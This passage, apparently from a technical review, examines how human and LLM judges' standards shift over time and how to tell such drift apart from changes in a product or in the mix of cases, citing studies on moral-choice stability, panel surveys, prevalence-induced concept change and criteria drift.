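Here q is the average of g before monitoring, and λ is the stake, which may depend on earlier results but not on the current one. This is a bet that the judge has become harsher, and reversing the sign gives a bet that it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, g averages q, so the game is fair. A fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 into 100. The judge scores answers on five criteria, and betting in both directions on each makes ten bets, so raising an alarm when any bet reaches 100 limits the total chance of a false alarm to 10%. If the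 judge's scores fall by 0.2, g falls by 0.1. With a stake of 1, wealth then grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors, or 245 answers. Random variation in the scores makes this slower.

The usual practice is to compare recent scores with the baseline after every observation and raise an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each comparison is another chance for a false alarm. In streams where nothing changed, this test raised a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for Li's.

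A rule then combines the two tests:

- If neither raises an alarm, nothing has changed as far as one can tell.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or at most W answers after it, the judge has changed.
- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not do so within W answers, the product has become worse.

The rule relies on the fact that a changed judge can affect both tests, while a worse product cannot affect the scores of fixed anchors. When both the judge and the product have changed, the rule attributes the problem to the judge, because the main test's scores are then unreliable.

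Li tried this on streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the first 300. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the rule identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. Li acknowledges that this case was partly easy, because the main test reacts only to falling scores and a lenient judge cannot trigger it. In the harder case, Li told the original judge to score more strictly, which lowered average scores on four of the five criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. With W = 300, the rule correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs, half of which also included a real decline in the product. It identified the product in the other 10, and in 29 when W was 50.

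Li repeated the experiments on summaries without adjusting anything. The strict instructions lowered scores more than they had in the original experiments, and the rule was right in all 120 runs. (The abstract gives the number as 240, but the detailed results cover 120.) The rule detected the more lenient judge in only 50 of 60 runs.

The anchors have to be re-scored often enough. In one simulation, only the judge changed, and its scores fell by 0.25. With the original schedule, the rule never wrongly attributed this drop to the product. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 answers, it did so in 48 of 60 runs, because the main test usually raised an alarm long before the anchor test did.

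### When the judges are people

Li's judges are language models, and human ratings serve as the fixed standard. Finding out whether human values have changed requires asking people again and comparing their verdicts with the earlier ones. A frozen reward model makes the comparison easier to interpret because its scores for the anchors cannot change. If people's verdicts on the anchors begin to differ from those scores, the verdicts have changed. If the two differ only on new cases, the model probably never learned to judge such cases. Chen and Pan's frozen image judge failed in this way.

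Testing people is harder than testing a language model, which scores an anchor as if for the first time. A person who recognises a case may repeat the old answer just to be consistent, which hides a real change. Researchers try to make recognition less likely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs of responses again after a long delay and in reverse order, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. New raters have no memory of the anchors, but they can show only whether the group's verdicts have changed, not whether individuals have changed their minds.

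Judges can also change within a session as they learn and tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in one session. One worker improved at first, was almost always right for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Earlier research summarised in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that performance tends to decline with session length and repetition. Fatigue shows up as errors in image labelling because each image has a correct label, but when people judge whether criticism is welcome, it can look like a change of opinion. It therefore makes sense to place anchors at the same points in every session.

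A third difficulty is that people are inconsistent even when their standards are stable. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers, and each was shown 80 of the examples again without being told. They gave the same label 61 and 67 times. The first person switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which suggests noise rather than drift. The second called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. A rise of that size would change only three or four of 80 labels. The second person's repeats showed two changes to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too little evidence to tell whether this person had become stricter.

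Inconsistency also weakens the guarantee behind Li's test. Li could calculate the baseline q exactly, because the original judge's scores for all the anchors were on file. With people, the baseline has to be estimated from a limited number of verdicts. If 200 people each gave one yes-or-no verdict and half approved, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points. Any error in the baseline makes the bets slightly unfair, so a test that runs long enough may raise an alarm even though nobody has changed.

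Finally, raters join and leave, which can change the average rating even if nobody's standards have changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses ratings of an AI agent over several months, recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. The overlap shows how much stricter one rater is than another, and one can subtract the difference. A single correction per rater may not be enough, because raters differed in how long a pause they considered too long but hardly at all in whether they reported that a video had frozen.

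### Measuring which part has changed

Anchors cover only the cases that someone chose in advance. If people also judge a sample of the new cases, one can compare the old and new data as a whole. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure the change in each part of the data by its KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure how far a language model had moved. Writing D for it, the two ways of dividing the data give

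D(x, y) = D(x) + D(y|x) = D(y) + D(x|y)

For the three histories of the blunt-criticism example, the values are:

| History | D(x) | D(y\|x) | D(y) | D(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of texts | 0.83 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| New verdict on casual texts | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| New balance of verdicts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0 |

The change in overall approval, D(y), is the same in every row, but the zero is in a different column each time, so one can tell the history from its position. Real samples never give exact zeros, so Maia Polo and colleagues add a significance test for each part. The test for P(y|x) is the least reliable, because its false-alarm rate can be trusted only if one can estimate P(y|x) well. The method also requires that any case possible in one setting be possible in the other.

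### Splitting a loss of accuracy

A large change in the cases may do no harm, while a small change in verdicts may do a lot. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore split up the loss of accuracy itself. They compare old and new verdicts only where the two settings overlap. For this they define a shared mix of cases, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both settings:

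S(x) ∝ P(x)P′(x) / (P(x) + P′(x))

If R(x) is the model's error rate on case x under the old verdicts and R′(x) its error rate under the new ones, the loss has three parts:

1. The average of R over the shared mix, minus its average over the old mix. This is the effect of meeting more of the harder familiar cases.
2. The average of R′ − R over the shared mix. This is the effect of changed verdicts.
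3. The average of R′ over the new mix, minus its average over the shared mix. This is the effect of cases that were rare or absent before.

In an invented example, an assistant predicts that people welcome blunt criticism of professional texts but not of casual ones. People's approval of it on casual texts has since risen from 30% to 45%. Users have also begun to submit children's stories, which the assistant treats like professional texts, though people welcome blunt criticism of only 10% of the stories.

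| Kind of text | Old mix | New mix | Shared mix | Error, old verdicts | Error, new verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 80% | 40% | 66.7% | 30% | 45% |
| Professional | 20% | 40% | 33.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Children's stories | 0% | 20% | 0% | unknown | 90% |

The error rate has risen from 28% to 44%. Moving from the old mix to the shared one lowers it by 1.3 percentage points, because professional texts are easier. The new verdicts then add 10 points, and moving to the new mix adds 7.3. The method counts the errors on children's stories as an effect of the new mix, although nobody knows how people would have judged such stories before. The 7.3 points may therefore include a change in people's standards for texts that appear only in the new mix.

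One cannot list every kind of case in real texts, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess whether a case comes from the old or the new setting. With samples of equal size, they weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it comes from the new setting, and each new case by the probability that it comes from the old one. Cases that the classifier cannot place count most. The method needs enough verdicts from the new setting to evaluate a model, which is far fewer than it would take to train one.

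They tested it on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(y|x). They had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they added education and retrained the model only on West Virginians, it reached 70% in Maryland too. Education was hidden context, something that affects the outcome but is missing from the record, like the waiting time in the example of the persistent cough.

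The split can also help identify the right remedy when the mix of cases has changed. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, most of the loss on the general population came from the third part. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in the training data, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

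The result depends on how one describes the cases. In a test with satellite images, one method trained a neural network to describe old and new images in ways that were hard to tell apart. Less of the loss in accuracy then came from a change in the mix of descriptions, and more came from a change in what a given description implied. The network was no more accurate on the new images than an ordinary one. Developers who train a reward model this way could erase differences between old and new cases, then mistake those differences for a change in human judgement.

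### Finding who is affected

An average can hide opposite changes. If approval of blunt criticism rises among young users and falls among old ones, the overall effect may be close to zero. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding groups in which accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. The user also sets a minimum group size. The method uses one part of the data to find the group whose accuracy seems to have fallen most, and the rest to test whether the loss is real or a chance pattern in the first part. It tests separately for losses due to changes in the cases and losses due to changes in the outcomes. If either test finds a group, a second round of tests looks for a few variables that could explain its loss.

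Such tests need a lot of data. In a simulation where outcomes changed for only one group, the method detected the change 56% of the time, even with 8,000 cases from each setting. The better of two existing methods detected it 26% of the time.

Knowing which group a model has become less accurate for can make it safer to update the model. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts who has public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and by 19.4% in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. Retraining the model for everyone improved it overall but made its predictions worse for some people. An update limited to the affected group and its demographic variables did slightly better overall and avoided much of that harm.

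In another case, Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions after moving it from a university hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. The tests identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both kinds of loss. The researchers suspected that the variable's definition had changed, and found that visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, the test no longer found a significant loss due to a different mix of patients.

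## Do people judge the same case the same way when it returns?

Several studies have repeated cases to test whether the same people judge them the same way each time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as time on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 choices, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came back in every session. The patients changed sides and their features appeared in a new order, so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

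Response stability is the percentage of times a person picks their more frequent choice when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, average response stability was at least 99% on three easy pairs, where almost everyone favoured the same patient. On three controversial pairs it was 86–88%, so people went against their usual choice 12–14% of the time. The abstract gives this figure as 10–18% across both studies, but the detailed results show 10–14%. Only five people never changed an answer.

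Careless clicking explains little of this inconsistency. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They weren't rushing either, since they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. People reversed their choices more often when the two patients' weighted totals were nearly equal, and this closeness was the best predictor of reversals.

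Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, held about 45 hours apart on average. Each session again had 60 choices, and the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and again did so more often when the choice was difficult for them. For patients A and B,

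difficulty = −|Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)|

where A_F and B_F are the patients' values on feature F, and β_F is the weight this person gives it. The highest possible difficulty is 0, when the totals are equal.

Six pairs are a small sample of anyone's views, so Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

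model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. It was lower for sessions further apart, but the rank correlation with time was only −0.12. (The paper's text calls the correlation positive, evidently by mistake.)

### Reversals without a change of mind

A person can reverse a verdict although their judgement function is exactly what it was. Suppose someone favours patient A with a fixed probability of 0.85 each time the pair appears. Over many showings they will go against their usual choice 15% of the time, which is close to what the kidney studies found. Any two of their answers will differ with probability

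0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts such reversals for close calls.

| Gap between the scores | Chance of the usual choice | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 1.73 | 85% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% |

This background variation makes real changes of mind hard to detect. Suppose 5% of people switch sides between two sessions and now choose B with probability 0.85. Their answers will differ between sessions 74.5% of the time, but the overall rate of differing answers will rise only from 25.5% to 28%. A developer would need more than 5,000 repeated choices at each interval to detect that increase reliably.

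Comparing intervals is still a sensible test, because a fixed probability produces as many reversals ten minutes apart as two weeks apart. Both research teams showed pairs twice within a session, so their data would allow the comparison, but the response stability measure combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions.

Boerstler and colleagues argue that people changed how they decided. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 88.6% when the researchers fitted models to an artificial judge who followed fixed rules perfectly. However, a person with fixed priorities who made some random errors would also fall short of 88.6%, so the gap could come from random errors, changes in how people decided, or both. The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 percentage points more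 than with each other. That comparison is uneven, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare people with themselves were fitted to one session each.

A group's combined answers can also hide how steady its members are. On one controversial pair, 53% of all choices favoured the first patient. If each person had chosen that patient 53% of the time, average response stability would have been about 60%. It was 86%, so most people leaned clearly one way or the other. A data set with one verdict per person could not distinguish these two situations, because both would show 53%. Individual reversals that cancel out are not a concept shift for a reward model of the group, but an assistant adapted to one user has to account for whether that user is undecided.

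People are no steadier when they compare answers from an AI system. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who chose one response with a fixed probability of 80% would be exactly this consistent, since their two choices would differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. (The scale included "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be preferences that changed to a tie rather than reversed.) Weak preferences were the least consistent, and the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. This makes the test more reliable but excludes the close calls, which Boerstler and colleagues point out are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

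### What a reversal can mean

Besides random error, a person may reverse a judgment because of fatigue, a preference that is still forming or a change in values. Keswani and colleagues looked for signs of these three causes by splitting participants at the median for each kind of stability into a more stable and a less stable group.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
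|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with shifting weights |

Splitting people at the median makes about half of any population "unstable", so the group sizes are weak evidence of how common instability is. The 196 people with stable answers did, however, increasingly decide by the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Tired people may have ignored the other features to save effort, in which case a system should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or people may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, in which case their later answers are better evidence.

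Their data cannot show which explanation is right. Ordinary tiredness seems the weaker one, because the simplification continued from one session to the next even though sessions took about 22 minutes and people usually had a day or two to recover, but boredom with the whole study could last longer.

People whose answers and models were both unstable could be changing their priorities or answering partly at random. Keswani and colleagues' evidence for shifting priorities is a running total of squared changes in each feature's importance. This total can never fall, and random answers would also raise it because they change the estimated weights. People with both kinds of instability also answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which is consistent with less careful thought.

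Models trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable in both ways than for the group stable in both. Some of this gap would exist even if nobody changed. If someone chooses A with a fixed probability of 0.85, even a perfect model will mispredict 15% of their choices. A better sign of change is error that grows with time since training. In the least stable group, error grew significantly for models trained on three of the four sessions tested, but by at most a few percentage points. So there is some evidence that the way people judge drifts over a week or so, and much stronger evidence that they judge inconsistently.

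Results are similar for sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by letting or making others die. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had people judge the same acts three times, 6–8 days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% switched between saying that the person should and should not make the sacrifice. Philosophers design these dilemmas to be hard, but Sinnott-Armstrong reports in *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (2022), a post about the study on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, that they were no less stable than other measures of moral judgement. In an earlier comparison in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that reconsidering one's reasons did not easily explain the changes. It is doubtful that people's values have changed if they reverse a verdict without having found a reason to.

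Some unexplained reversals follow a pattern, however. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, tested an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode a label such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times in all for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions largely stayed in place, with agreement of 0.47–0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the labels was only 0.17–0.29, although the expert had invented them. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same label one step earlier or later than before. One reader is weak evidence about people in general, but the result suggests how a verdict can change in an orderly way while the person still sees the case much as before. A rater could similarly shift the point at which a criticism counts as "harsh".

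Statistical models of labelling can miss such changes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j is error due to the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the rater's lasting tendency and σ_ijt is situational noise from causes such as hunger or distraction. The model helps separate a hard item from an unreliable rater. But only σ depends on the occasion, so if a rater really changes their mind, the change will appear as noise.

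### Waiting for a third answer

Two answers cannot show whether a change will last. Sociologists have worked on this problem with panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people at intervals of years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how an answer y changes over time:

Active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + ν_t

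Settled dispositions: y_t = U + ν_t

The term ν_t represents whatever influences the person at time t. Under active updating, it changes the starting point for all later answers. Under settled dispositions, it affects one answer, and the person then returns to a baseline U.

A third answer can distinguish a lasting change of mind from chance variation. Someone with a fixed 85% chance of saying yes has a 25.5% chance of giving different answers the first two times. When that happens, the third answer has a 50% chance of matching the second, and this 50% holds for any other fixed probability. If people have changed their minds for good, the third answer will match the second more than half the time.

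Kiley and Vaisey give an example from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It asked 2,259 people three times over four years whether abortion should be legal after rape. Between the first two interviews, 257 of them, or 11%, changed their answer. If none of these changes were lasting, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the surplus of 18 as the number whose views had changed for good. That is probably too low, because the 129 expected by chance is half of all 257, including those who had changed for good. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Even then, the people who had changed for good would be less than 2% of the sample.

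For all 183 questions they studied, Kiley and Vaisey estimated a more general version:

expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

The weight φ is 0.5 if the first two answers predict the third equally well, and approaches 1 if only the second helps predict it. β measures how predictable the third answer is. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of them there was no evidence of lasting change. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people under 30 showed lasting change.

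The highest φ was for confidence in the leadership of the US executive branch. It reached 0.95 in the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, because a new president took office between the first two interviews. The question had the same wording but was now about someone else, which is another example of hidden context.

If everyone becomes more tolerant by the same amount, the change affects the constant α but not φ, so the method can miss a shared change in learned values. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly addressed this by comparing models with and without a change in the average. They analysed 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. A model with constant individual baselines and a constant population average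 fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably. They stress that "settled" means people's departures from their baseline do not last, not that people always give the same answer.

Four years may be too short to notice slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six longer-running panels and argued that people's attitudes and values continue to change lastingly after their formative years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) points out that the two sides differ less than they seem. Lersch found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but the average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. In a normally distributed population, that would move someone from the middle to about the 53rd percentile.

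Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured how much people change instead of whether they do. They examined 609 questions about attitudes, values and behaviour from seven panels in five countries, and divided the variation in answers into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55–70%, temporary fluctuation and error for 22–37%, and lasting change within people for 3–8%. Lasting change was especially small for views on gender roles and civil liberties, and larger for questions about life satisfaction or personal finances, where people's circumstances may have changed.

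For most values, then, a system that learns an adult's settled view should stay roughly right for years, as long as it does not treat a single answer as the settled view. But the surveys mostly measure general attitudes. Someone may hold the same view of free speech for decades and still waver over whether a particular post should be removed.

### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can change a great deal even if hardly anyone changes their mind, because older people die and younger ones take their place. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that in 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55% of those born before 1928, 37% of those aged 27 to 44 and 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, only a quarter of all Americans favoured a ban, yet views within each of these generations had barely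 moved. Generational replacement alone can explain the fall. If a tenth of adults now belong to the middle generation and everyone else shares the view of the youngest, support for a ban should be 0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 26%.

This is concept shift for the population, though hardly any individual has changed their views. A model of the average American's views in 1972 would have become outdated, even though a model of one person's views might have stayed accurate for the rest of that person's life. Researchers can tell whether people changed their minds or were replaced by people with different views only by asking the same people again, or at least the same generation.

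Judgments of same-sex relationships are the best-documented exception. Downey reports in *Sexual morality* that the share of Americans who consider same-sex relations wrong hardly changed between 1972 and 1990, then fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years, and has risen slightly since 2020. Throughout the half-century, nearly everyone continued to say that extramarital sex is wrong, so a population can abandon one standard while keeping another.

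Replacement is too slow to explain such a fall. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all adults are replaced in 30 years, and that 85% of those who die disapprove compared with 35% of those who come of age. Replacement then lowers disapproval by 0.5 × 50, or 25 percentage points. The rest of the fall must have come from people in the other half changing their minds. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) makes this kind of division with real data from 1973 to 2018, separately for three periods, because the balance between the two processes can change.

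Other evidence points to change within individuals. Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a national panel from 2008 to 2016 and conclude in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* that opinion moved too fast for generational replacement to be the sole cause. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports that acceptance rose at roughly the same rate in every generation, though older generations started lower. All six gay rights questions that Kiley and Vaisey tested showed lasting change within individuals. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in recent years, but they found that this shift came mainly from generational replacement.

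The difference between the two issues matters for an assistant that serves the same users for years. Most of its older users would have kept their view of marijuana, but many would have changed their view of same-sex marriage. In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, about a third of the people who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage said it was because they had come to know someone who was gay, and a quarter said it was because they had grown older, become more open or thought about the issue more.

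## Does meeting new cases change the standard people judge by?

Covariate shift requires that people judge each case the same way when the mix of cases changes. But a new mix can itself change people's judgements, even within a single session. When it does, the causal argument for a stable P(y|x) no longer holds, because it relies on the premise that judgement does not depend on how often each kind of case occurs.

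### When the thing people look for becomes rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots for half a second each and asked whether each one was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the bluer half of the range. For some students, the bluer share then fell in steps, reaching 6% after dot 350. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students saw an even mix throughout and judged the colours the same way at the end as at the start.

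As examples of a concept become rarer, people apply the concept more widely. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. They ran seven experiments, each with a comparison group that saw a constant proportion of examples.

| What changed | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots became rarer | 21 | More dots called blue |
| The same, after a warning | 39 | More dots called blue |
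| The same, with some students asked or paid to be consistent | 91 | More dots called blue, in every group |
| The same, gradually or all at once | 37 | More dots called blue, equally in both groups |
| Blue dots became more common | 22 | Fewer dots called blue |
| Threatening faces became rarer | 48 | More faces called threatening |
| Unethical research proposals became rarer | 84 | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

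The last experiment is the closest to value learning. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had rated for how ethical they were. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching instead. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

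Telling students that blue dots would become less common did not reduce the effect. In the third experiment, Levari and colleagues asked some students to give the same answer if they saw a dot again. They asked others to do the same and also offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. The statistical measure of the effect was 22.0 with neither the request nor the bonus, 27.8 with the request alone and 15.3 with both. The request alone therefore did not help, but the request and bonus together reduced the effect by 30% compared with neither. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so a larger one might reduce the effect further.

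That measure is hard to translate into verdicts, but *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from a replication with 60 younger and 60 older adults. At first, 19% of the younger adults judged a dot to be blue when its color was a third of the way from purple to blue. By the end, after blue dots had become rare, 73% did. For one research proposal on the unethical side of the scale, rejections by younger adults rose from 33% to 50%. On the logistic scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses, the first shift is 2.4 and the second is 0.7. Devine and colleagues admit that such examples are anecdotal, and the average shift may be smaller.

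Older adults changed less. The share of them calling the same dot blue rose from 30% to 58%, and the effect on their ethical judgements was not statistically significant.

### Contrast with recent cases

One explanation is that people judge each case partly by comparing it with those they have just seen. Devine and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, which one of them, Wilson, had proposed in 2018. In simplified form:

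P(blue) = sigmoid(a + b × this dot − c × recent dots + d × recent answers)

The minus sign represents contrast, which makes an in-between dot look bluer after a run of purple dots. The last term has the opposite effect, because people also tend to repeat their recent answers.

Suppose that colours run from −1 (very purple) to 1 (very blue), that "blue" answers count as 1 and "not blue" answers as −1, and that recent dots and answers enter as averages, with a = 0, b = 5, c = 2 and d = 0.5. With an even mix of blue and purple dots, both averages are 0, and a slightly purple dot at −0.2 has a 27% chance of being called blue. When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, the average recent dot is about −0.44, and contrast alone raises the chance to 47%. If a fifth of recent answers were "blue", the tendency to repeat answers lowers it to 40%. Older adults repeated their answers more in the dots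 task, which may partly explain why they changed less.

Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* discusses another comparison-based account, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by combining its position between the extremes with its rank among the items they have seen. For example, a dot might be 40% of the way from purple to blue. With an even mix, 40% of the dots are more purple than it is. When 94% of dots come from the purple half, 75% are more purple. If position and rank count equally, the dot's standing rises from 40% to 58%, which puts it on the blue side of the midpoint. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study in which Levari stretched the range of the rare category as its prevalence fell, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. The prevalence effect shrank or disappeared.

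*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more successful replications with colours. Range-frequency theory and a rival model could both predict the size of the shift and how it developed, so the exact mechanism is still open.

If contrast is the whole explanation, the probability of a verdict given both the case and the recent cases stays fixed. Someone who records only the case will see P(y|x) change, because the recent cases are hidden context, but the students' values need not have changed. Their standard should also move back when the old mix of cases returns. The experiment in which blue dots became more common fits this, although it used different students from those whose concept had widened.

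We also don't know how far the effect extends beyond rapid judgements. Devine and colleagues note that Levari and colleagues found their smallest effects with proposals, which came about 5 seconds apart, while dots came 0.85 seconds apart. In Devine and colleagues' own study, older adults took 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal than younger ones. The slower pace may weaken contrast, or people who take more time may be trying to be consistent. A rater who spends five minutes on a long response could be much less affected, but these experiments did not test that.

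### Feedback can reverse the effect

The opposite happens in simulated airport baggage checks. People miss more guns and knives when weapons are rare, because they become less willing to call an unclear object a weapon. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the direction of the change depends on whether people learn if their answers were right.

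Lyu and colleagues had people judge online whether dots were blue while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the 51 people whose data they analysed called more dots blue, as in the original experiments. When the same people learned after every dot whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they rarely say "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue".

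A second experiment replaced the dots with rounded and bumpy shapes. Feedback again made people stricter about the rare category. People who then did the task without feedback kept the stricter standard and did not widen the category, so a standard can carry over from one task to the next.

Machines trained on correct answers behave like the people who received feedback. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on labelled sequences in which one category became rare. On a test set with the same imbalance, the network recognised only 61% of the rare items, but almost everything it assigned to the rare category belonged there. A learned judge's standard may therefore not shift the way people's standards do.

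Results for social judgements are less consistent. Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's, which would be odd if it depended only on the mix of bodies they saw. Even the result for women is uncertain. In the original experiment, 419 young women saw either a growing share of thin bodies or a stable mix, and those who saw more thin bodies became more likely to call others overweight. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of published psychology studies, repeated the experiment with 201 women and found no significant effect. The estimate was in the same direction but much smaller, 0.53 compared with 3.85.

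Clearer Thinking does not consider this strong evidence against the effect. The bodies people found hardest to classify were slightly heavier than the original researchers had expected, and fell in the category that the design made rare. The women therefore saw few of the images likely to show a change. The planned sample was also probably too small. The effect is well established for colours, has support for ethical judgements by young adults, and remains doubtful for body size.

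### Criteria that come from the outputs

The students judging dots had only one question to answer. People who evaluate a language model must also decide which qualities matter, and that decision may depend on what the model produces.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, such as a length limit or a suitable tone, which the user can edit. EvalGen then writes several possible checks for each criterion while the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. It keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

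Nine practitioners who used language models in their work tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept revising their criteria afterwards, and people also went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs, because some criteria depend on which outputs a person has seen.

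A revised list of criteria does not by itself mean that P(y|x) has changed. Suppose a dietitian asks for cheap, balanced meal plans, then sees one containing peanuts for a patient with a peanut allergy. The dietitian will add a rule about allergies, but would have rejected that plan on the first day too. A changed grade is better evidence, since the same person has judged the same output differently, but the person may still be correcting an oversight. The study was qualitative and had nine participants, so it establishes that criteria drift happens but provides little evidence of how common it is.

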